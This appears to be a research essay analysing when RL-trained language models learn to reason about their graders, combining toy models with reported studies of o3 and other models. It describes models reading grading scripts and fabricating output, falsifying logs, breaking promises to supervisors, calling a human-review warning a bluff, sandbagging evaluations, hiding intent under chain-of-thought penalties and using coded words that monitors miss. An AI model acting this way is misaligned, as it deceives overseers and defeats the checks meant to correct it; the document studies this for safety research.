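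Under this formula, how much each token lowers b depends on the range of lengths among the attempts. If they range from 1,000 to 2,000 tokens, 500 tokens of grader inference lower b by 0.5. If they range from 20,000 to 70,000, the same 500 tokens lower it by 0.01. If every attempt contains the same 500 tokens, b stays the same for all of them, so the penalty can select against grader inference only when some attempts leave it out.

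### Short answers and long agent runs

Suppose again that the coding agent writes 500 tokens about what its grader probably checks. That is half of a 1,000-token answer but 1% of a 50,000-token agent run, in which the model reads files, edits code and runs tests over many steps. The table compares two ways of penalizing this reasoning when passing the hidden tests earns a reward of 1.

| Total length of the run | Share taken by grader inference | Added penalty under Levin's Kt | Reward lost at 0.0002 per token |
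|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 tokens | 50% | 1 bit | 0.1 |
| 10,000 tokens | 5% | 0.07 bits | 0.1 |
| 50,000 tokens | 1% | 0.0145 bits | 0.1 |

As in the earlier comparison of penalties, only the flat per-token penalty stays as strong as the run gets longer. But developers could hardly use it on long runs. At 0.0002 per token, a 50,000-token run loses 10 points of reward to earn 1, so the agent would do better to give up immediately. To keep the total penalty for such a run to 0.1, developers would have to lower the rate to 0.000002 per token, which would reduce the penalty for 500 tokens to 0.001.

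Long episodes therefore weaken the runtime reply under any penalty developers are likely to use, provided the amount of reasoning about the grader doesn't grow with the run. An agent that spends 500 tokens reasoning about the tests before each of 30 edits uses 15,000 tokens, or 30% of a 50,000-token run. If it reasons once, writes down its conclusions, and spends 20 tokens consulting them before each edit, the total is 1,100 tokens, or about 2%.

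An agent with tools can also look for the grader instead of reasoning about it. Reading a short grading script takes few tokens and leaves the agent much less to guess. Højmark and colleagues report that both early and late checkpoints of o3 searched for the grader or opened a grading script in up to a third of samples on tests designed to reveal reward-seeking. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) describes a case in which Claude Sonnet 3.7 had to summarize several articles, one of which was missing. The model opened the scoring script, saw that it checked only the format of answers, and made up a summary of the missing article.

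### Metagaming in OpenAI's o3 run

The best public evidence on how much models write about graders comes from Schoen and Nitishinskaya's metagaming study, which covered part of o3's reinforcement learning. An automated monitor flagged metagaming (reasoning about outside feedback or oversight) in the model's chains of thought, and the researchers tracked the share of samples that contained any, averaged across environments.

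That share rose on a set of alignment evaluations, which put a model in situations where it could misbehave, and on a set of hard engineering tasks that OpenAI uses internally to measure capability. One excerpt, from a coding task with no solution, contains reasoning about whether hidden tests will run after the model submits and whether they will detect its workaround.

OpenAI also tracked a narrower kind of reasoning, in which the model recognizes that its alignment is being tested. On the alignment evaluations, this rose from 2% to 20.6% of samples, although the model had not trained on such environments. On the capability evaluations, it stayed at zero, so the growth of metagaming on engineering tasks must have come from thoughts about scoring and monitoring in general.

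In Log Falsification, the environment in which a model has to record values above a required limit, the share of o3's samples with metagaming rose steadily while the number of reasoning tokens stayed roughly constant, both per sample and per message. Because o3 fitted its thoughts about the grader into reasoning of about the same length, the researchers could rule out the explanation that it had learned to write more about everything.

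For the runtime reply, this means that a policy can reason about graders more often without becoming slower. The reasoning may still have taken the place of tokens that would have helped with the task. The measure also counts a sample with one passing remark the same as one with pages of speculation. Log Falsification was an evaluation, so training never penalized the model for what it wrote there. The habit must have developed in the training environments and carried over, which suggests that its drawbacks there were too small to stop it.

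Successful reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score by exploiting a flaw in its grader, stayed very rare across the training environments during this period. A steady supply of exploits therefore does not explain why the model reasoned more about graders. The reasoning may have helped it earn reward by predicting legitimate requirements more accurately, or it may have made little difference.

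### Where the model metagames

The model reasoned about its grader more on some tasks than on others. In an online discussion of the study, Schoen said that metagaming was nearly absent on very simple coding tasks, such as a benchmark of basic Python exercises, but common when the model was asked to fix bugs in a codebase. The model would then consider what hidden tests were likely to check and how the grader probably worked.

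Schoen also saw almost no such reasoning in single-turn questions about AI research, or in a set of about 100 scenarios where a user explicitly permits an action that might look alarming, such as changing security settings. The exception was a scenario in which the user wanted a realistic phishing email for a training course. The model was unsure whether following the instruction was acceptable, and it reasoned at length about what the test might be. Schoen's informal rule is to imagine a model that has seen only capability tasks scored by their outcome, and to ask when thinking about feedback would have been useful to it.

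A controlled comparison supports the same conclusion. In an environment called Sandbagging QA, OpenAI told the model that it was taking an evaluation and that scoring above a certain threshold would block its deployment. As training went on, the model reasoned more and more about the evaluation. In a second version, scoring below the threshold would block deployment, so the model had no reason to underperform, and its reasoning about the evaluation did not increase.

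The coding agent can use fewer tokens on average by reasoning about the grader only on some tasks. If it writes 500 tokens about the grader on one task in five and none on the others, it averages 100 tokens per task, and it uses them where a stored rule is least likely to be enough. A stored rule is more likely to be enough for a basic Python exercise, which has an obvious solution and fairly predictable tests, than for a large repository, which leaves open many choices that hidden tests might depend on.

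Training between the late checkpoint and the released o3 lowered metagaming only from 62.1% to 58.3% in the impossible coding task and raised it from 23.5% to 54.5% in Sandbagging QA. Metagaming seems to be rare in real use. Automated flagging and manual review confirmed it in about 0.01% of conversations in a sample of recent coding sessions by OpenAI's own staff, and in about 0.03% of the model's turns in a sample of ChatGPT traffic. These two figures aren't comparable, because they cover different models and use different units, and both omit anything the automated monitor missed. Still, both are thousands of times lower than the rates in the impossible coding task. A policy that reasons about graders this selectively uses almost no extra computation on it in ordinary conversation.

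### A hint in an obscure programming language

*A toy environment for exploring reasoning about reward* tests how much effort the same o3 checkpoints will put into finding out what earns reward. The prompt asks for one kind of number, but a line of metadata hints that an odd number will be rewarded instead. The researchers call the share of odd answers the gaming rate.

They compared an early checkpoint, a late checkpoint and the released o3. The late checkpoint consistently had the highest gaming rate across different wordings of the instruction. To check that it wasn't just obeying any conspicuous line in the prompt, they renamed the reward field. The model followed the hint increasingly often over training when the field was named "score" or "grade", but did not follow it when the field had a name such as "cost" or "loss".

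The researchers then wrote the hint in Brainfuck, a programming language with eight commands that is notoriously hard to read. Their program has about 500 symbols, nearly all of them plus and minus signs that raise or lower a stored number. At each dot, the program prints the character for the current number. The output is "reward = value % 2", which sets the reward to the remainder after dividing the value by two, so odd numbers earn 1 and even numbers earn 0.

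To decode the program without executing it, a model has to count each row of signs and keep a running total, and one miscount makes every later character wrong. By the end of the run, o3 could do this entirely in its chain of thought, and it then followed the hint. The user had asked only for a number, so nearly all of this reasoning went into working out the reward. A policy that had learned in training to limit its reasoning about the grader would probably have ignored the program and answered the question.

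The result is limited as evidence about the runtime burden of reasoning about the grader. The late checkpoint was more capable than the early one, and may have followed the encoded hint more readily partly because it could decode it. The hint also appeared in the prompt, whereas the graders of real tasks are usually hidden. Finally, the researchers did not penalize the model for length, so the experiment shows how it behaves without a length penalty, though its earlier training may have included one.

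Other variations make it unlikely that the model misunderstood what the user wanted. Some late-checkpoint answers still followed the hint after the researchers wrote that doing so would be misaligned and that they did not want it. Warnings about audits reduced the behavior but did not eliminate it. When the prompt stated that a human would read the reasoning behind any violation, the model sometimes argued that this was a bluff because the dataset was too large for anyone to review. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is an outside evaluator's report on the July incident in which OpenAI agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. It attributes the attack mainly to the agents' wish to understand how their scoring worked.

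### Disputes over the transcripts

A critic of the metagaming study objected that its definition of metagaming depends on what lies outside "the narrative of the scenario", which has no clear boundary. A model sees only text, and two people could write the same prompt with different intentions. The same chain of thought about grading would be metagaming if the writer saw grading as outside the task, but ordinary diligence if the writer expected the model to consider it as part of knowing what a good job would be. The critic also pointed out that the study doesn't include the instructions given to its monitor.

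If the critic is right, the metagaming rate overstates how many extra tokens a reward-seeker needs. Some of the flagged reasoning is an attempt to work out what an unclear request means, and an intent-follower would have to write that too.

The critic's main example was a transcript in which o3 answers a question from a dataset that tests models' awareness of their own situation. The question gives a passage of text and asks whether developers are using that passage to oversee the model's behavior. o3 speculated about who had written the question and tried to remember which dataset it came from. The critic also found the question ambiguous and had to look up the paper to learn which answer its authors wanted.

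Schoen replied that the study had included this transcript because it was hard to interpret, and that other examples are clearer. In one, a model given an engineering task decides not to cheat because something might be monitoring its actions, although the task never mentions a monitor. Schoen agreed that the concept needs a better definition, and had earlier said that turning one of these transcripts into a single coherent story was like reading tea leaves. The chains of thought are reasonably good evidence that the model was thinking about graders, but much weaker evidence that a particular thought led to a particular action.

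The critic also doubted that current models seek reward in everyday use. In the critic's programming work, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol gave useful advice and didn't look for ways to score well. A model that treated every conversation as a graded task would waste an enormous number of tokens on strategies that work only in training. The critic distinguished "reflexes", habits that earned reward in training and persist in any context, from the flexible pursuit of reward, which usually requires written reasoning. Most of the annoying behavior in ordinary use looked like reflexes. The critic suggested, but had not tested, that models pursue reward flexibly when the context looks like a graded task and otherwise behave much as users want.

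Schoen answered that other users do see models exploit their tests in routine coding, and the critic accepted that experiences could differ with the kind of work. Their views on this point are fairly close. The reflexes the critic described are task heuristics, and the suggestion that whether a model relies on reflexes or reasoning depends on context fits Schoen's observation that o3 metagamed on some coding tasks and hardly at all on others.

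### Shorter reasoning and hidden reasoning

A length penalty might make a policy think less about its grader, or only write less about it. Neither Moonshot's report nor the o3 study measured which. The nearest experiment, reported in OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025), penalized a model for "bad thoughts" about exploiting its tasks rather than for the length of its reasoning. Most of the misbehavior continued, and the model learned to hide its intent.

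A length penalty is less likely to teach concealment as such, because it penalizes every token equally, whatever its content. But a policy can save tokens and still make the inference, by moving familiar steps into its forward passes or by using shorthand. During o3's training, words such as "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator" became more frequent and increasingly referred to oversight from outside the task. Schoen and Nitishinskaya needed extensive manual review to notice them. They don't attribute these words to a length penalty, but such vocabulary would let a model refer to its grader in a single word, which a monitor looking for explicit mentions of reward could miss.

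In Log Falsification, metagaming fell from 54.9% of samples at the late checkpoint to 2.7% in the released model, and misaligned actions fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. The model may have learned to behave well for the intended reasons, or it may have learned to stop putting its thoughts about graders into words. The researchers were still working on a way to tell which. The drop followed safety training, so it isn't evidence about length penalties, but a drop after a length penalty would be just as ambiguous.

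Behavior is a less direct measure, but it doesn't depend on what a model happens to write. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues tested how often models exploit a flaw in a task's scoring, in eight settings, when they have more or less room to reason. In one setting, the model writes code that must pass a set of tests, one of which expects a wrong answer. In another, it must reach a sales quota that it can meet only by recording invalid sales. For the Claude models and Gemini 2.5 Pro, low effort meant 2,480 reasoning tokens and high effort meant 16,000. OpenAI's models and Gemini 3 Pro have built-in low and high effort levels.

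If exploiting a scoring rule required long reasoning, a small reasoning budget should largely prevent it. All six models exploited their tasks more often at high effort than at low effort, but the error bars overlapped for three of them. Every model also had at least one setting in which more reasoning reduced exploits. With more reasoning, the Claude models recorded invalid sales less often, while o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro recorded them more often.

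The two Claude models' exploit rates were highest, or tied for highest, with reasoning switched off. Those exploits needed no written inference, so they look more like stored habits, and in the Claude models a little reasoning may have let better intentions affect the answer. The settings also made the scoring unusually easy to understand. In one multiple-choice setting, the prompt stated which wrong answer would earn the most points, so a model had nothing to infer. Cutting the reasoning budget would probably matter more where the grader is hidden.

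The same researchers compared four pairs of open models before and after reinforcement learning on reasoning. Exploit rates rose by 32% to 170%. The average rise was 301% in the coding settings and 43% in the others, and much of the training had used coding problems. The trained models also mentioned relevant features of their environments more often, such as that a made-up answer could still score well. The researchers could not tell whether the trained models thought about such things more or only wrote down more of their thinking.

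## When modelling the grader earns back its cost

Reinforcement learning scores an episode only after the policy has finished, so the score reflects any reward the policy lost by thinking about its grader. Training can still favor that thinking if it gains the policy more reward than it loses.

Suppose the coding agent earns an average reward of 0.60 per repository when it relies on stored heuristics, and 0.70 when it works out what the hidden tests and the reward model favor. Suppose also that working this out lowers the reward by 0.05, through a length penalty or through tokens taken from the fix. The net gain is

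0.70 − 0.05 − 0.60 = 0.05,

so training strengthens grader inference despite its cost. If the heuristics later improve to 0.68, the net gain becomes −0.03 and training favors the heuristics, though the inference takes exactly as many tokens as before. The cost alone can't tell us which policy wins.

A 0.05 reduction in reward would be high for a long agent run. In the earlier 50,000-token example, reasoning about the grader lowered the reward by only 0.001, so the heuristics would have to reach 0.699 before the inference stopped being worthwhile.

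### How reward-seeking spreads in a toy model

*Physics of RL* describes this competition with a small mathematical model. It assumes that every attempt at a task either contains reasoning aimed at reward or doesn't. Let p be the probability that it does, S the average reward when it does, and H the average reward when it doesn't. The policy's expected reward in one environment (one type of training task) is then

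p × S + (1 − p) × H.

The essay calls S the reward-seeking skill and H the local skill, because H comes from heuristics that may not help elsewhere. The difference S − H is the skill gap. All three quantities lie between 0 and 1, and training changes their log-odds, which for p is ln(p/(1 − p)). Gradient ascent on the expected reward changes the log-odds at these rates:

- for p: a_p × p(1 − p) × (S − H)
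- for S: a_S × p × S(1 − S)
- for H: a_H × (1 − p) × H(1 − H)

The constants a_p, a_S and a_H, called "learnabilities", set how fast each quantity responds to training. Reward-seeking becomes more common while S is greater than H. Each skill improves in proportion to how often the policy uses it, so a policy that rarely reasons about reward improves slowly at it. Both skills can eventually reach perfect reward.

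In a single environment, reward-seeking can take over in two ways. It may earn more from the start and spread before the heuristics catch up, or it may start with no advantage but improve quickly enough to soon pull ahead. One commenter on the essay thought the second plausible because a policy that thinks about reward might try more promising strategies, even if it is bad at them at first. But the same commenter also found it quite plausible that narrower motives would make the best strategies easier to notice and learn.

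### Why more environments can help

The model also lets learning in one environment carry over to others. If N environments are all alike and a fraction c of each update transfers between any two of them, each learnability is effectively multiplied by

1 + (N − 1)c.

Suppose c is 0.1 for the habit of reasoning about reward and for the skill of doing it well, but zero for heuristics. With 101 environments, the habit and the skill develop 11 times as fast as in one environment, while the heuristics develop no faster. An initial skill gap then has much more effect before the heuristics close it.

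According to *Physics of RL*, adding training environments always favors reward-seeking if the skill of modelling the grader transfers much better than anything else. If that skill and the habit of seeking reward transfer about equally well, adding environments favors reward-seeking only when reward-seeking already earns more or the skill is very quick to learn.

The essay defines the critical diversity as the smallest number of environments, N, at which reward-seeking wins. The smaller the share of episodes, p, in which the policy reasons about reward before training, the more environments reward-seeking needs, and the relation is close to a straight line on logarithmic scales. The equations suggest this is because the habit's growth is proportional to p when p is small, and also to N when there are many environments. So if a policy that starts out reasoning about reward in 1% of episodes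 needs 100 environments, one that starts at 0.1% needs about 1,000.

The essay also reports simulations of up to 10,000 environments with different starting skills and learnabilities, and with more transfer between similar environments. Reward-seeking again became more common as environments were added, as long as it earned more on average than the heuristics and transferred at least as well. The simulations don't predict how many environments a real training run would need, because the distances between environments were rescaled to bring the critical diversity into a convenient range.

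Nobody yet knows the values of the model's constants for a production training run. *Physics of RL* considers it hopeless to extract them from existing runs and proposes smaller experiments instead. Researchers would build environments where reasoning about reward helps by a known amount, fine-tune a language model to do it occasionally, and measure how the habit spreads to environments outside the training set. The closest evidence about the skill gap in a frontier model is that reward fell when Anthropic suppressed Claude Fable 5's representations of the grader, but that experiment couldn't show how much reward heuristics would have earned instead.

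### Adding a cost to the model

*Physics of RL* leaves out penalties on long reasoning, and one commenter asked for a cost term. The commenter's intuition was that if reward-seeking generalizes and local skill doesn't, reward-seeking should win because it reaches the same performance without learning each skill separately. But if reward-seeking works only by drawing on local skill in each environment, the commenter expected training to improve the local skill instead.

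The commenter's costs include learning and holding a skill, whereas the runtime reply concerns a cost that recurs in every episode. The following extension, which isn't part of the published model, adds only the recurring cost. If grader inference lowers reward by k, p grows in proportion to

S − k − H

instead of S − H. With S fixed at 0.70 and k at 0.05, the inference becomes more common until H reaches 0.65 and less common after that.

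The runtime cost has a larger effect than this shift suggests. If the heuristics improve steadily from 0.60, grader inference without the cost starts with an advantage of 0.10, which shrinks to zero when the heuristics reach 0.70. With the cost, it starts with half that advantage and loses it in half the time, so the total push toward reward-seeking is about a quarter as strong. If the heuristics don't transfer, a rare reward-seeking habit needs about four times as many environments to become dominant.

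A runtime cost also changes where unlimited training would lead. In the original model, training stops pushing on p once both skills earn perfect reward, so whichever approach is ahead can stay ahead. With any positive cost k, grader inference is still worse by k at that point, so the heuristics eventually replace it. This could take extremely long, because a policy that nearly always reasons about its grader rarely acts on heuristics alone, and so in this model the heuristics get little training.

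All of this assumes that a policy that reasons about its grader can't use its heuristics, which *Physics of RL* calls unrealistic. A footnote suggests letting the reward-seeking skill rise as the heuristics improve. Suppose, for example, that grader inference prevents a quarter of the reward that heuristics would otherwise lose:

S = H + 0.25 × (1 − H).

When heuristics score 0.60, inference again raises the reward to 0.70. When they score 0.68, inference raises it to 0.76, a net gain of 0.03 after the runtime cost of 0.05. Inference stops being worthwhile only when the heuristics reach 0.80. In this version, its value depends on how much the policy can learn about its grader that its heuristics don't already cover. A reward-seeker that stores much of what it learns, as the earlier discussion of caching suggested, would fit this version better than the original one.

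### When heuristics also carry over

With a fixed training budget, each new environment also adds to the store of separate heuristics and leaves fewer episodes for training each one. The inference routine stays the same size and uses the same amount of compute per episode, however many environments there are.

Suppose the budget is a million episodes, and the heuristics for each environment take 400 bits. Their reward starts at 0.60, rises by 0.01 for every 100 episodes in their own environment, and stops rising at 0.68. Grader inference always gets a reward of 0.70, minus a runtime penalty of 0.05.

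| Environments | Episodes in each | Bits for all heuristics | Final reward from heuristics | Final net gain from inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10,000 | 40,000 | 0.68 | −0.03 |
| 2,000 | 500 | 800,000 | 0.65 | 0 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 4 million | 0.61 | 0.04 |

The heuristics in the last row would fit into about two million parameters at 2 bits per parameter, so a large model could store them. Grader inference has the advantage there because 100 episodes are too few to learn the heuristics.

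This result is fragile because it assumes that training in other environments does not improve the heuristics. If an episode elsewhere improves them even 1% as much as an episode in their own environment, the 999,900 other episodes in the last row are equivalent to another 9,999 in their own. The heuristics then reach 0.68, and inference again trails by 0.03.

Many useful rules transfer far better than that. "Handle empty input" helps in almost any repository, and one commenter on *Physics of RL* pointed out that arithmetic probably generalizes well without being reward-seeking. In the toy model, if heuristics transfer as well as the habit and skill of reasoning about reward, adding environments speeds up all three equally and gives reward-seeking no relative advantage. If heuristics transfer better, adding environments helps them more. Diverse environments therefore favor grader inference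 mainly when they have little in common except that something scores the work.

A habit that transfers between environments can spread to ones where it loses reward. Suppose grader inference has a net gain of 0.05 in each of ten environments and a net loss of 0.03 in an eleventh, and a tenth of each update carries over. If the habit is equally common everywhere, the ten environments together push it up by 0.05 in the eleventh, which outweighs the loss there. Once the habit is almost universal in the ten, it has little room left to grow there, so less carries over and the habit starts to decline in the eleventh. If training ended before then, the policy would reason about its grader even where a stored rule would get more reward.

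### What the model does before training

Starting habits matter even more when neither way of working has a clear advantage. *Toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics*, a post from the research group Geodesic, examines this for a single task. If two patterns of reasoning earn the same highest reward, the one more common at the start becomes steadily more dominant, because training samples it more often and so strengthens it more. If both coding agents write the same code and thinking about the grader has no cost, this effect could determine which agent's way of reasoning becomes dominant.

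A more common pattern can also grow faster at first even if it earns less. Suppose a new coding agent uses stored heuristics in 20% of its attempts and grader inference in 5%, and fails to apply either in the rest. The heuristics earn 0.60, inference earns 0.65 after a deduction for its runtime, and the average over all attempts is 0.30. In Geodesic's model, each pattern's update is its probability multiplied by how far its reward exceeds the average. The update is therefore 0.20 × 0.30 = 0.06 for the heuristics and 0.05 × 0.35 = 0.0175 for inference.

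Geodesic shows that the pattern with the highest reward eventually wins if the policy follows the exact gradient for long enough. Real training uses random samples and stops at some point. In Geodesic's simulations with small batches and large steps, runs from the same starting point ended up with different patterns, depending on what the policy happened to try early on. Such chance differences could outweigh the effect of a small runtime cost, which is a concrete form of the slack Carlsmith describes.

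Geodesic's model has only one task, and the group lists training on several tasks as an open extension. The starting probabilities are also unknown when the model is applied to language models. Pretraining gives a language model many coding habits, so heuristics have an early advantage on familiar repositories, but the pretraining text also covers tests and graders. On an unfamiliar repository, the starting probabilities of heuristics and grader modelling may be closer.

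### The case for a specialist

Even if reasoning about the grader took no compute, a policy that did it might earn less than a specialist. Carlsmith calls this the "not your passion" argument and illustrates it with two brick-stackers, an enthusiast and a man working for a distant payment. In the toy model's terms, H may be higher than S because the enthusiast has spent the whole time refining tastes and rules about bricks.

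Carlsmith finds the argument more plausible if a model's goals aren't separate from its skills. A coding agent's "goal" might be a mixture of preferences and habits, such as disliking duplicated code and checking edge cases, rather than a distinct goal that it hands to a general planning procedure. Such an agent would have a performance advantage over one that had to work out from some other goal why each of these things mattered.

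He also gives reasons to doubt that the human comparison carries over. A person stacking bricks for a million years would get tired and discount distant rewards, but a trained network need not. People with purely instrumental motives perform well in many settings. The richest people aren't all passionate about money itself, though he notes that many seem to care intrinsically about something close to it, such as status or winning.

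The argument was also aimed at schemers. Carlsmith counts a policy that directly wants reward within the episode among those with the advantage over schemers, because it focuses on the reward rather than a distant goal. The original comparison is that caring about paperclips later is less direct than caring about reward. Using the argument against reward-seekers therefore requires a further comparison, that caring about reward is less direct than caring about bricks. This seems reasonable, but the gap is smaller because a reward-seeker has no distant goal to reason from.

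The brick example also favors the specialist because both people do the same task for a million years, and stored rules work best when the task never changes. If the employer changed the required pattern every morning without announcing it, the man working for payment would have more reason to study the employer, while the enthusiast's taste in brickwork might or might not match the new pattern. Training on many repositories with different hidden tests falls between these cases.

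### Changing what a model believes about its grader

A policy that gains from modeling its grader should change its behavior when its beliefs about the grader change. Højmark and colleagues tested this by giving two copies of the same model opposite beliefs. They trained one copy on invented documents in which the grader prefers one coding style and another authority prefers the alternative, and the other on documents with the preferences swapped. They then gave both copies the same coding tasks, without mentioning the preferences in the prompt.

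The other authority was either the users of AI coding tools, OpenAI's leadership, or European law, which served as a control because it should matter little to how a model writes code. The styles were deliberately neutral, such as list comprehensions or explicit loops, and double or single quotes. Each copy read about 9,200 documents, with equal amounts of text about the two authorities. The measure is the difference

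rate of a style when the grader prefers it − rate when the other authority prefers it.

The gap is zero if a model uses comprehensions in 70% of its answers under both sets of beliefs, and 100 percentage points if it always sides with the grader. For most averages, Højmark and colleagues used differences in log-odds instead, so that a change would still show up when a style was already very common or very rare.

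To check the method, the researchers first trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, each to please a different authority: the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method identified the right authority for all three. The version trained to please the grader showed an 81-point gap in the grader's favor when the grader's preference conflicted with the users'. On three other sets of coding tasks, the version trained to please users leaned slightly toward the grader. The researchers attribute this to weak training. The original model already leaned toward the grader, and the version trained to please users had moved toward users on all four sets.

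They then applied the method to four checkpoints from o3's reinforcement learning, training 36 copies of each to cover every combination of style, authorities and preferences. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the model sided with the grader more strongly at the late checkpoint than at the early one, whichever authority opposed it. Gaps between two authorities other than the grader changed comparatively little. The increase was clearest on short Python tasks and on a task about keeping promises. Results elsewhere were mixed, and on coding tasks combined with ethical dilemmas the gap between grader and user probably shrank.

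The largest effects came from beliefs about honesty. One copy learned that the grader rewards completing the task at any cost while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty, and the other learned the reverse. In the test, a coding agent can finish its task only with a restricted editing tool, and to get the access it needs, it must promise a supervisor never to use that tool. The table shows the share of runs in which it made the promise and then broke it.

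| Checkpoint of o3 | Grader rewards completing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

At the early checkpoint, both sets of documents reduced promise-breaking well below its original rate. Højmark and colleagues suspect that so much text about honesty made the model more honest in general. The difference between the columns is therefore more informative than either rate alone. They found the same pattern on Log Falsification, where the gap was small at the early checkpoint and large at the late one.

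They also tested two models that Redwood Research had trained to exploit coding tasks by editing the test files. For gpt-oss-120b, this training raised the average shift toward the grader's preferred way of building lists from 33 to 86 percentage points on short Python tasks. For Kimi K2.5, an open model from Moonshot AI, the shift rose from 2 to 15 points. Redwood independently had the impression that gpt-oss-120b learned to seek reward faster than Kimi K2.5 and reasoned about it more openly.

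### Why fixed heuristics would not produce these shifts

A stored rule such as "build lists with a comprehension" contains nothing about graders. The two copies of a model start with the same rules, see the same prompts, and read about both coding styles. If the documents only made a style more familiar, the copies would change in the same way and the gap would stay near zero. A large gap can appear only if a copy connects the grader with a style and that connection affects its code.

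The result for the models that edit test files supports the same point about exploits. Their larger shifts suggest that training on exploits strengthened a more general tendency to produce what the grader rewards, in addition to any narrow tricks it taught, such as marking difficult tests to be skipped. Such tricks alone are unlikely to explain the shifts, because the documents never mentioned the tricks that Redwood's training had rewarded, and skipping tests has nothing to do with how a model builds lists.

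Højmark and colleagues considered whether the late o3 checkpoint might just find the documents about graders more believable than the others. They asked the early and late checkpoints to rate how realistic the documents were. The late one gave slightly lower ratings for all the authorities and showed no growing preference for the documents about graders. They treat this as weak evidence because a model's stated rating may not match how strongly it absorbed a document. They also didn't check broadly for other changes that the fine-tuning might have caused.

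Stored heuristics probably still determined much of the models' behavior. The early checkpoint broke its promise in 24% of runs even when it had learned that the grader rewards honesty, and changing that belief changed the rate by only 16 percentage points. A policy that mixes heuristics with beliefs about its grader would behave this way. The part that depended on those beliefs grew during training.

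None of these experiments measured how much computation the models spent. As in the earlier experiment with facts about reward models, the documents also contained much of what the models would otherwise have had to infer about the grader, and typing single quotes takes no more effort than typing double ones. The experiments show that the models were inclined to use their beliefs about graders, but not that deriving such beliefs was worth the computation. Still, if that inclination had seriously lowered reward in o3's training, its growth would be surprising.

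The evidence for growth comes from one training run, at checkpoints without safety training, and mostly from short coding tasks. Developers usually train models further before releasing them, and that training might change how the models respond to beliefs about graders. The researchers didn't vary the number of environments, so the run doesn't test the prediction that diversity favors reward-seeking. They also had to adjust their documents and training recipe many times before the method worked reliably, so finding no gap in a new model could reflect a poor setup.

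### Beliefs that the model doesn't retrieve

As o3's training progressed, it had less difficulty bringing up implanted beliefs while working. Højmark and colleagues examined the 20% of samples with the longest reasoning from ten sets of tasks that combine coding with an alignment dilemma. The early checkpoint mentioned the implanted preferences in about 1% of these samples, and the late one in about 11%.

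Every checkpoint could name the grader's preferred style almost perfectly when asked, so better memory doesn't explain the increase. The late checkpoint also mentioned the preferences more often in reasoning of similar length. This fits the earlier finding that o3's metagaming became more frequent on one task without longer reasoning. The gap in favor of the grader also grew among samples of similar length, so longer thinking doesn't explain that growth.

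More frequent recall explains part of that growth, but probably not all of it. When the researchers kept only samples in which the model recalled the preferences correctly, the combined gap still very likely increased. Few samples were left for this check, because at most 1.1% of the early checkpoint's answers on any of the ten added sets passed the filter. A belief could also affect the code without appearing in the written reasoning, so the models may have used it more often than the low recall rates suggest.

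Low recall may have hidden any tendency Kimi K2.5 had. On the promise task, it mentioned the implanted preference about error handling in only about 1% of samples and almost never used the preferred style, whichever authority preferred it. A policy that doesn't recall a stored belief about its grader uses almost no computation on that belief, but doesn't benefit from it either.

Even when Højmark and colleagues stated the grader's preference in the prompt for a short coding task, the models often wrote the code without considering it, unless another instruction told them to think about the authorities' preferences. A policy may have learned that it can do well on tasks this simple without working out what the grader prefers.

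The gpt-oss-120b model that had learned to exploit tests sometimes made the opposite mistake and searched elsewhere for an answer already stored in its weights. After it had read documents saying which coding style users prefer, the researchers asked it about that preference in a plain chat. In 23 of 96 samples it treated the question as a task whose answer lay in an outside source. It used up its effort trying to search a repository, the web or a hidden prompt, none of which it had access to, and gave no usable answer. Højmark and colleagues attribute this to a habit it acquired in training of hunting for information about graders.
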